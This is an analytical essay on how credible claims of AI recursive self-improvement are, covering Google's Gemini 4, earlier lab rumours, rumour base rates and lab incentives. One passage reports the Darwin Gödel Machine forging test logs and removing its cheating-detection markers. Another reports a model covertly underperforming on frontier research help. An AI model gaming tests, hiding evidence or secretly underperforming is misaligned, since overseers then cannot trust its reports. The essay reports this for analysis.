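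Jain's job title further strengthens the innocent explanation of the screenshot, since DeepMind had a research area with RSI in its name. His remark about quotas is also more specific than most. A team that prefers Argon to chips expects more from extra AI labour than from extra experiments. But he gave no figures for how much Argon or how many chips the team used.

Google's safety report on Argon, published at about the same time, gave much less dramatic figures. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end speedup of AI research and rated the risk from such a speedup as low for now. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. Google also compared Gemini's rate of improvement before and after 1 April 2026, using an internal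 index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before that date and by 0.118 after it, about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The report matters because it covers the months in which the rumour arose. Argon scored above the earlier trend, and Google attributed this to more investment and compute, not to AI doing the research. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepMind had made a breakthrough in RSI by September and was already benefiting from it. Still, a difference that is not statistically significant may be real, and a modest acceleration would probably not show up in a few months of data. Google also has reasons to be cautious. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research, so a claim of rapid acceleration in a safety report would have consequences that the same claim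 in a promotional video would not.

Three more Gemini 4 models followed: Carbon at the end of October, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Carbon reached the top of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. On 20 November SemiAnalysis, which in August had put Google's chance of leading the industry again at zero, posted a joke apology form. 凤凰网's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis crossed out one word of its old headline, "Gemini is cooked". The boxes it ticked on the form included one for not having read the model card.

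The apology settled whether Google could still make leading models, which SemiAnalysis had been wrong about, but not whether Google had used RSI to make them. A rumour of only a strong new Gemini would have been correct. 凤凰网 attributes the models to large-scale training, several parallel lines of development and practice on real engineering tasks. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also spending around $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, and a company with that budget can catch up without RSI.

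At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that advances in RSI had contributed to the faster releases and better performance. Several outlets summarised the interview, but their reports all rest on this one executive's statement. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* and Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* both emphasise his promise to keep human oversight. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not disclose how large the self-improvement was.

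According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu said that the improvements came largely from bets DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no big sudden change. Those bets date from about April or May, when Brin was pushing for better coding models. Some of them may well have concerned RSI, and Google had used its AI agent AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini even before then. But gradual improvement from decisions made in spring fits poorly with lyra's message, which congratulated DeepMind as if something had just happened.

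Kavukcuoglu's explanation also goes further than the safety report of six weeks earlier, though the two may be compatible. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon came out after that report, and AI may have contributed more to them than to Argon. He may also have been using "RSI" in its broad sense, in which case he could credit it without claiming it had raised the overall pace by much. An update of the 92-test index that included Neon and separated out the effect of compute would help decide between these explanations.

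### The rumour against the five versions

If the rumour meant only that AI was assisting DeepMind's work, it was true but not new. AI had written more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, according to the Argon report, and Google had announced its agentic loops before lyra posted.

The rumour was partly true if it meant that employees were delegating work to AI. The share of code changes they delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. About 88% of changes still needed human edits, and people checked every change before release. Argon could solve only about half the tasks in an internal DeepMind test. The loops behind 3.8 Flash were probably also delegated work, but Google has not described them in enough detail to be sure.

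The claim of measured acceleration is the hardest version of the rumour to judge. In September the public had only release dates and enthusiastic posts, not measurements. Google's October figures are consistent with an acceleration of around 30%, but they do not establish one, let alone show that AI caused it. Kavukcuoglu's interview makes it more likely that AI contributed, since he was in a position to know, but he also had models to promote and gave no numbers. The claim is best judged unproven as of September, though a modest acceleration was plausible by the end of November.

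The claim of autonomy was almost certainly false. According to the Argon report, people at DeepMind remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why training runs went wrong. In October, Brin himself described researchers and models working together.

Nothing in the episode is evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Google's own index had not yet shown even one statistically clear increase in speed, let alone a series of them.

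## How earlier rumours and announcements turned out

Several rumours came before the DeepMind one, most of them about OpenAI. The table lists nine claims made between September 2023 and March 2026. Its last column gives the time until someone confirmed, denied or withdrew each claim.

| Date | Source | Claim | Outcome | Time to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Jimmy Apples, an anonymous account on X | OpenAI has achieved AGI internally | No confirmation; OpenAI's chief executive made a joke of it | About a week |
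| November 2023 | Unnamed sources, via Reuters | OpenAI's project Q* may be a breakthrough towards AGI | The project existed and apparently led to the o1 model | About ten months |
| August 2024 | Anonymous "strawberry" accounts on X | OpenAI is about to release a new reasoning model | OpenAI released o1 | About a month |
| September 2024 | Matt Shumer, head of a start-up | Reflection 70B is the best open model in the world | Other people could not reproduce its scores | Days |
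| January 2025 | Posts on X | OpenAI has AGI behind closed doors | OpenAI's chief executive denied it | Days |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | A "larval version" of RSI has begun | True if it means AI assistance | True when he wrote it |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Meta has seen "glimpses" of AI improving itself | Too vague to score | None |
| October 2025 | Kevin Weil, OpenAI | GPT-5 has solved ten open Erdős problems | Weil withdrew the claim | Days |
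| March 2026 | Leaked Anthropic drafts | Anthropic has a much stronger model, Claude Mythos | Anthropic announced the model | About two weeks |

### Claims that OpenAI had AGI

Jimmy Apples posted "AGI has been achieved internally" on 18 September 2023. Readers found the post cryptic and many dismissed it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. A week later Altman wrote the same sentence on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about runaway machine intelligence. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* reported that he then edited his comment to add that he was "just memeing" and that AGI would not be announced in a Reddit comment.

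Altman's comment added nothing to the original post, because he was repeating a phrase that had been going round for a week, but until the edit it seemed to readers like confirmation from the best-placed witness. Some people then turned to the account's reputation. On 28 September a forum post, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* (Jorterder, 2023), called the source a credible insider. A commenter trying to check this could report only that people said the account had made correct predictions before. Even a real record of correct predictions would have helped little if it consisted of launch dates and model names, because someone can overhear those without knowing what the model can do.

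The claim came back in January 2025 and went viral on X. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Altman again tried to calm the "hype". His denial is weak evidence, because a company with a secret AGI might deny having one. OpenAI's later conduct is much stronger evidence. In September 2026 the company proudly announced a research "intern" that worked under people's direction and often needed their help, which it would hardly have done if it had had AGI for three years.

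### Projects and models that turned out to exist

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, Reuters reported on a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Unnamed sources told the agency that some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI, although it could so far solve only school-level mathematics. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak", which acknowledged that it had some basis.

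Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's Q* project had been renamed Strawberry. In September OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The link between Q* and o1 rests mainly on press reports, but if it is right, the sources were correct about the project and its subject. They were also right that it mattered, since other labs soon built reasoning models, but wrong if they meant that AGI was near.

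In August 2024, several social media accounts hinted that OpenAI's new model, code-named Strawberry, was about to appear, and Altman joined in by posting a photograph of strawberries. OpenAI released o1 about a month later, but this is poor evidence that the accounts had inside knowledge, because the press had already published the code name and anyone could guess that a release was coming at some point.

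The most accurate leak came from a company's own drafts. In late March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left unpublished material about a model called Claude Mythos where outsiders could find it. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and announced it in April. The DeepMind screenshot showed a model name without describing the model's abilities, but the Anthropic drafts described what Mythos could do, including its skill at hacking. These descriptions also proved accurate. Anthropic's staff had written the drafts for publication under the company's name, so they contained claims the company was prepared to defend.

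### Claims about what a system had achieved

The claims about Reflection 70B failed quickly because anyone could test the model. Shumer announced it in September 2024 with benchmark scores that put it ahead of every other open model, and published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. People who downloaded it got much lower scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but the corrected versions did not settle the dispute. In October his collaborator published new, lower results and traced part of the difference to an error in the scoring code. If Reflection had been an internal model, outsiders would have had only the original scores.

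Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom replied that his site listed them as "open" only because he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a difficult and useful literature search, finding already published solutions that Bloom had missed. Weil deleted his post.

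In June 2025, Altman opened a blog post with the claim that "the takeoff has started". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explains that "takeoff" is the AI industry's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. But Altman meant that researchers were using AI to develop better AI. He mentioned scientists who, by their own estimate, were two or three times as productive, and conceded that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code autonomously. The assistance was real, but his opening line suggested much more.

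Kahn thought new research supported Altman. His main example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system built by Jeff Clune and a team from Sakana AI. The system tests a coding agent on a benchmark, then has it read the logs of its performance and rewrite its own code to make one improvement. Working versions go into an archive, even if they score lower than the versions they came from, so that the system can return to an older version when a line of changes stops helping. After 80 generations, the score on SWE-bench, a programming test, had risen from 20% to 50%. On another coding test, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

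That is literally self-improvement, but of a limited kind. The system rewrote the software around a language model (its harness) and did not train a better model, and people had chosen the benchmark. The system also sometimes cheated by claiming to have run tests that it had not run and forging the logs. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the cheating. They caught it because they kept a complete record of its changes that it could not alter. When a system grades part of its own work, a rising score needs that kind of check.

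In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", but he gave no details that anyone could check. Al-Sibai, in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Is Now Seeing Signs of Advanced AI Improving Itself*, noticed that on a call with investors the same day Zuckerberg did not mention the glimpses and said only that Meta was developing such models. The difference is informative because executives have more reason to be careful with investors, who can sue over false statements. Al-Sibai also pointed out that limited forms of self-improvement already existed, such as Voyager, a program researchers built in 2023 that plays Minecraft and keeps rewriting its own code with the help of GPT-4. If programs like Voyager count, almost any large lab could have made the same claim as Meta.

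### What the pattern is worth

All three reports that a project or model existed (Q*, Strawberry and Mythos) proved correct. Of the six claims about achievements, four failed or were never supported, one was true in a weak sense and one was too vague to score. Much of this difference follows from what the claims assert. Labs always have unreleased projects, so a rumour that OpenAI was working on something secret would have been true in any month since 2023. Existence is also easier to confirm, since a product launch is enough. Confirming an achievement requires a definition and a test, and people may still disagree about the result.

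The difference in accuracy may also be real, because many people at a company know a model's name, including testers, engineers and press officers, while far fewer know what it did in an experiment and whether the result held up when checked again. A leaker is more likely to come from the larger group. Nine cases are too few to show how much this matters.

These nine claims can't provide a base rate, because the share that held up depends on how strictly they are scored. A strict scorer, who accepts a claim only if all of it held up, might accept only the Mythos leak, for a rate of 1 in 9, or 11%. A generous scorer could add Q*, the strawberry accounts, Altman's larval RSI and even Zuckerberg's glimpses, for a rate of 5 in 9, or 56%.

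The sample is also skewed towards famous cases, and a rumour usually becomes famous because it is spectacular or concerns a closely watched company. Six of the nine are about OpenAI, and two of those concern the same project. Nobody keeps a list of the anonymous posts that attracted a few hundred readers and came to nothing. Including just 20 of them would lower the strict rate to 1 in 29, about 3%, and the generous rate to 17%.

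### Merger rumours

A proper base rate requires collecting rumours by a fixed rule and following all of them. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) did this for newspaper rumours about company mergers. They searched the 33 largest US newspapers from 2000 to 2011, traced each rumour to the article that first reported it, and found 501 rumours about 354 firms. They counted a rumour as accurate if anyone made a public bid for the firm within a year, whether or not the deal went through. They also tried stricter definitions.

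| What has to happen | Share of the 501 rumours |
|---|---|
| A public bid within a year | 33.3% |
| A public bid within six months | 27.5% |
| A public bid within one month | 15.8% |
| A bid from the company the article named | 15% |
| A bid within one month from the company the article named | 8.4% |

The rate falls by three-quarters from the first row to the last, although the articles are the same. Claims about AI should follow a similar pattern. "Google has a better model coming" resembles the first row, because many different events would make it true. "Google's AI built that model without people" is far more specific, so it needs a far lower prior.

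Some features of an article predicted its accuracy. Rumours about large firms with famous brands came true less often, probably because such stories attract readers even when the evidence is thin. Rumours came true more often if the article gave a takeover price, discussed possible bidders or described advanced negotiations, and less often if it relied on words such as "maybe" and "appears". Accuracy also varied by reporter. Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal broke 24 of the stories, and 62.5% of them proved accurate, nearly twice the average. Ahern and Sosyura could calculate this because they counted false rumours as well as true ones, and newspapers keep their archives. Anonymous accounts are harder to assess because they can delete their wrong claims, and their admirers tend to remember the correct ones.

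Even readers with money at stake believed merger rumours too readily. The average target's share price rose 4.3% more than the market on the day of the story, then lost 1.4 percentage points of that gain over the next ten days. Susan Shu's team followed more than 300 merger rumours on Twitter between 2009 and 2014 and, according to Boston College, found that heavily tweeted rumours were no more likely to come true than the rest.

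The 33% figure is imperfect because it counts a rumour as false if two companies really were negotiating but gave up before making an announcement, and as true if an unrelated buyer turned up eleven months later. A merger bid is a public event with a date, so merger rumours are a fair guide to rumours about product launches. They are a poor guide to rumours about RSI, which may never produce an event that everyone recognises.

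### Bird flu rumours

During the bird flu outbreak of early 2004, an officer at the World Health Organization's regional office in Manila searched the media and the organisation's own network for rumours of new outbreaks. The office passed each rumour to the country concerned, whose health authorities had to show that they had investigated it properly. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) reports that 9 of the 40 rumours, or 23%, were true.

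That average combines two very different groups. Of the 16 rumours about outbreaks in animals, 8 were true, but only 1 of the 24 about outbreaks in people was. Someone who applied the 23% to every rumour would have been far too sceptical about outbreaks in animals and far too credulous about those in people. A single base rate for all AI rumours would mislead in the same way.

The office also resolved true rumours faster. It confirmed them in 2.7 days on average and never took more than five, but needed an average of 9.3 days to establish that a rumour was false. So any rumour still open after the fifth day turned out to be false. This pattern can't be applied directly to AI labs, which have no duty to answer and may keep a model secret for months. It applies better to claims that a lab would want to prove. If a company announces a breakthrough and has published no results a year later, its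 claim is less likely to be true.

### Rumours inside organisations

Researchers consider workplace rumours much more accurate. Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia surveyed employees and interviewed public relations professionals about rumours from their own experience. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* gives the result as "most workplace rumors are 95 percent accurate". That could mean a typical rumour got 95% of its details right, or that 95% of rumours were true. In City's interview *Say What?*, DiFonzo used the second meaning, saying that rumours can be right "as much as 95 percent of the time" if they circulate in an established network, among people who have some credibility with each other and want to find out the truth.

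His best example is a list of people due to lose their jobs at an organisation in Rochester. Staff passed it around a week before the official announcement, and it was entirely correct.

The figure is probably too high as a general rate because it depends on memory, and people remember a rumour that led to a colleague losing her job better than one that faded within days. In a related survey, *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia asked communications executives at large companies and heads of public relations firms about rumour episodes they had experienced. Ahern and Sosyura avoided relying on memory by working from archives, and the bird flu team did so by logging rumours as they arrived.

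Even so, it is credible that office grapevines are much more accurate than newspaper speculation, because researchers have found reasons for the difference. Employees badly want to know whether their jobs are safe, and they can often ask someone who knows. American soldiers in the Second World War could ask their officers whether a rumour was true, and DiFonzo's encyclopedia article *Rumors* describes the rumours in that group as highly accurate, unlike those after natural disasters, which tend to be false. *It happened to a friend of a friend* adds that accurate rumours come with precise sources, as in "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked". The listener can judge whether John would know, and can blame him if he was wrong.

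Bordia and DiFonzo argue in *Rumors during organizational change* that people who want facts spread more accurate rumours than people who want to strengthen a friendship or look important. Fact-seekers often admit their uncertainty and ask whether anyone else has heard the same thing. Tentative language was a bad sign in the merger study, but a newspaper that writes "maybe" has usually published all the information it has, whereas a colleague who says "I'm not sure about this" is inviting a correction. A hedge on social media could be either, so it helps to check whether the person later corrects the post.

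Rumours among staff at an AI lab are probably accurate about matters such as which team is getting more chips or when a model will ship. Much of that accuracy is lost once a rumour spreads outside the lab, because readers on X do not know who the source is, cannot ask a manager and lose nothing by passing on a mistake. Some also enjoy being the one with inside information. A report in which several current employees independently describe something they have seen deserves some of the trust we can place in workplace rumours, while an anonymous hint deserves almost none.

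Workplace rumours that are reliable on other subjects may still be wrong about recursive self-improvement. Everyone in an office eventually learns whether a rumour about layoffs was true, but a lab's own staff may disagree about whether AI caused the lab's progress, because that is a research question.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Someone who had dismissed every claim in the table would have been wrong about reasoning models and Mythos. Some forecasters have made comparable mistakes by expecting too little progress, and their errors are easier to score because their forecasts included dates or probabilities.

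In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Coulom, who had said he disliked making predictions, knew the existing methods as well as anyone but could not have known how well a new one would work.

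A larger set of errors concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and scores forecasting tournaments, asked when an AI would win a gold medal. The median answer was 2030 among its AI experts and 2035 among its superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts had given about a 9% chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters about 2%.

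People who followed AI progress closely were also surprised. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky recorded a disagreement about the same contest. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected much more abrupt progress, would commit only to a probability above 16%.

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is biased, since events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve. The institute's finding is more serious because its forecasters also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks in the same tournament. These misses were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised scores on all the tests together. Four or five misses may therefore amount to one large error. But the forecasters still consistently underestimated progress, and the generalists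 did so by more than the experts.

Surveys of AI researchers have also shifted towards earlier dates. In 2022 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. A 13-year change in one year suggests that the first forecast left out something important, though it does not show that the second is right. Some researchers revised their views again after METR's review of Anthropic.

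Sceptics of particular companies can be just as wrong, as SemiAnalysis was when it dismissed Google in August 2026. Most of these errors concern what a model can do, so they are a better reason to take a reported capability jump seriously than to believe a claim of autonomy. A gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence that an AI can choose a research direction or find out why a training run failed. There is less evidence about forecasts of research speed. The August 2025 forecasts of growth in effective compute run to 2029, so nobody can score them yet.

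Underestimates also attract less attention than false rumours. People can quote a failed rumour and name the account that posted it, but ignoring a true report usually leaves nothing to quote. That mistake goes on record only if the person had given a number beforehand, in a forecasting tournament or a bet, so the public record probably makes excessive scepticism look rarer than it is.

Believing a false rumour and underestimating future progress are separate errors, and a person can make both. In September 2023 it was wrong to believe that OpenAI already had AGI. It was also wrong to expect that AI would take another twelve years to win a gold medal in mathematics, since it took less than two. Rejecting the rumour was sensible, but doing so was not a reason to expect slow progress.

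## Why such claims spread and who gains from them

Nearly everyone who makes, repeats or denies a claim about recursive self-improvement has something to gain by doing so. These interests often conflict, sometimes within a single company, so finding that a speaker has a motive is less useful than it seems.

### Who gains when people believe the claim

Labs that are raising money gain most directly. In November 2026 Anthropic opened its share sale with a roadshow video, a pitch to prospective investors. Willison (2026) published extracts from a transcript. In the section on computing with co-founder Tom Brown, Anthropic says it looks for "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less compute. It expects to find them faster as it approaches RSI, because Claude will be able to discover them "entirely by itself". An investor who believes this has a reason to expect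 Anthropic's advantage to grow. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that RSI was the core business plan and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it.

A lab that seems to be behind has a different reason to talk about RSI. Since its rankings don't help its case, it can say that RSI will produce gains later. Google was in this position in September, when Brin was pushing his staff towards RSI.

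Reputation also helps with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects some candidates name such a practice to show they would fit in. Earlier investors and employees who own shares also profit if investors believe the company is ahead. Brad Gerstner, whose firm co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, defended the share sale in September by posting that "The market knows how to price risk".

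Leak accounts gain followers, and X pays eligible accounts partly based on the engagement their posts get. Reporters gain readers from a dramatic story, though a reporter at an established newspaper also has a reputation to protect. Both can limit their risk by writing "signs of" or "potentially".

Advocates of a slowdown need people to believe that recursive self-improvement is near. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* says that an open letter supported by OpenAI and Anthropic rests on the assumption that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI R&D. If they are not, the case for preparing to slow down is less urgent. Nonprofits that warn about AI also need donations, which such claims may help them raise.

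Opponents of regulation can argue that RSI is hype, so there is nothing to regulate, or that it is real, so a country that slows down may lose the race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Other opponents suspect that the leading labs want rules that keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made this charge in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

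### Reasons to say less

Labs also have strong reasons to play down what their systems can do. Several have promised stricter safeguards once a model crosses a set capability threshold, and a company that reports a lower capability avoids the expense and delay of those safeguards.

Such claims may also lead governments to restrict a lab. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but did not specify the concern. The order came soon after Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, but nothing shows that the essay caused it. Even so, any lab that saw a competitor suddenly lose customers would hesitate to advertise a dangerous new ability.

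Labs also have a reason to stay silent when they want to protect trade secrets. The best proof of RSI would be a list of the improvements AI had discovered and the compute each one saved. Anthropic considers its multipliers a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate, so it has good reason not to publish such a list. A lab with a real breakthrough may therefore be as vague as a lab with nothing to show.

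Public alarm can also hurt a lab. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on RSI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

It is hard to tell from a company's motives which way its claims are biased, and Anthropic's prospectus is an example. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* emphasised the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. Anthropic had a reason to sound reassuring because it was selling shares, but it also wanted the legal protection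 that comes from listing every danger.

Readers therefore cannot tell from a speaker's motive alone whether a claim is too strong or too weak. They can learn more by asking how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry some information when the speaker and the listener want similar things. A costly signal is an action that is too difficult or expensive for someone making a false claim to imitate. Michael Spence's example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) was education. Employers can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get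 one.

Suppose a speaker gains G from a false claim, has a probability p of being exposed, and loses L if exposed. Lying is profitable on average only if G is greater than p × L. If a lab would gain $1 billion and has a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter it. At a 50% chance, that threshold falls to $2 billion. Claims about recursive self-improvement are hard to check, which lowers the chance of exposure, so even severe penalties may not deter exaggeration.

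The risk of exposure can greatly change how much an announcement should shift a reader's beliefs. Suppose the prior probability of a breakthrough is 10%, and a lab would announce one 90% of the time if it had happened and 60% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an announcement raises the probability to only about 14%. If the lab had the same motive but the risk of exposure cut the rate of false announcements to 10%, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 50%.

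| Channel | What the speaker can lose | Errors that cost the most |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous post | Followers, though the owner can open a new account | Almost none |
| Interview | Personal reputation | Specific claims that others can check |
| System card, a lab's safety report on a model | Trust of regulators and evaluators, and possibly fines | Understated dangers |
| Securities filing | Damages to shareholders and penalties from regulators | False facts and omitted risks |

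An executive has more to lose than an anonymous account. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. But a claim too vague to disprove carries little risk for the speaker. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that the singularity, a later name for Good's intelligence explosion, had arrived. Xataka's *Ya estamos en la singularidad de la IA* pointed out that he had made a similar claim a year earlier and that nobody had agreed on how to recognise the threshold.

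Misleading claims in system cards carry somewhat more risk for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for companies of this size, so the main deterrent is probably that evaluators or former employees might contradict the card.

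On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* presented the new coding model to customers as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, published the same day, stated that the model did not reach "High" capability in AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches that level if it helps each OpenAI researcher roughly as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024.

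The two statements are compatible. Futurism's *Creation Myth* explained that OpenAI's team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. Such assistance is the weakest version of RSI, but OpenAI's researchers may still have found the change dramatic. In a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), the company wrote that many of them considered their jobs fundamentally different from two months before. OpenAI had a reason to make the model's role sound large in the launch post and small in the card. Substantial help below the High level is consistent with both statements and more credible than either read alone.

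False claims carry the heaviest penalties in securities filings. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue a company over a false statement in a registration document without proving that it meant to deceive them. The law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, says in the Hindustan Times article *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing risks limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes.

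Because of that protection, a company rarely suffers for warning of a risk that never materialises, but it can face serious consequences for leaving one out. Anthropic warned investors that self-improving models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", but it would have had reason to include this warning even if it thought RSI was many years away. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the company expects RSI soon. A filing's figures for past revenue deserve much more trust.

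### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published the year's most disputed statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing its share sale. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called on the industry to slow down and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then global coordination.

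Critics had already noticed that Anthropic's June essay on RSI appeared days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe the call for an option to slow down was genuine, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was also telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. His argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere, since a sincere person can also propose rules that suit his company.

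Amodei mentions in the essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture regulators. His supporters reply that he has warned about AI for many years. He worked on its risks in 2016, long before Anthropic had shares to sell. Clark gave Axios another explanation for the publicity in June, saying that Anthropic wanted to "socialize the concept" and reach lawmakers before they heard about it from others. Amodei's long record is good evidence that he believes AI is dangerous, but much weaker evidence for his new claim about the summer, which needs measurements to support it.

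The essay was also an odd way to attract investors. Hindustan Times reported speculation that Anthropic's bankers might lower the valuation or postpone the sale because of it. If Amodei only wanted a higher price, he could have described the acceleration without asking for a slowdown. But the essay may have excited some investors even if it frightened others, and the sale went ahead in November.

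Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was letting evaluators in. Slowing down depended on other companies and governments. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so most of the plan would put Anthropic at little disadvantage to its rivals. The commitment to evaluators is more credible because they may publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This makes any false claim Anthropic makes about its own progress more likely to be exposed.

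Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had proposed a harder test in June. He argued that a lab that wants to slow recursive self-improvement and has the best model should stop using that model for its own frontier research. At the time, Anthropic was doing nearly the opposite. It had disclosed that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would secretly give less effective help with building frontier language models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said its reason was that recent models could accelerate their own development, but the policy would also have hindered competitors. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

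In November Anthropic went some way towards meeting Howard's test. It now waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help build future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security.

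These steps seem to put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, though the rise could have had other causes. Outsiders also can't easily check whether training would otherwise have started in November. In Mowshowitz's view, the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice.

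### Employees who speak for themselves

Warning the public can cost employees more than it costs their employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. His resignation is strong evidence that he meant what he said, since someone who wanted to raise the share price would be unlikely to give up his shares.

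Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, has collected testimonies from lab employees who deny that their warnings are marketing. These denials are weak evidence, because a marketer would say the same. What each speaker risked is more informative. A current employee who criticises the company under their own name may lose a job and future references, whereas one who repeats the company's public position risks almost nothing and may own shares that benefit. The barriers to speaking out make testimony rarer but more credible. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a project that surveyed frontier-lab employees about these barriers, so that insiders would have support when they needed it.

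Palisade has interests of its own. *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade Research's appeal for donations, cites press coverage of the group's findings and offers donors matching funds of up to $1.1 million. This does not make the testimonies false, but an organisation that wants to alert the public will tend to look for worried employees, who are also more likely to volunteer. Readers therefore cannot infer from ten alarming interviews what share of a lab's staff agrees.

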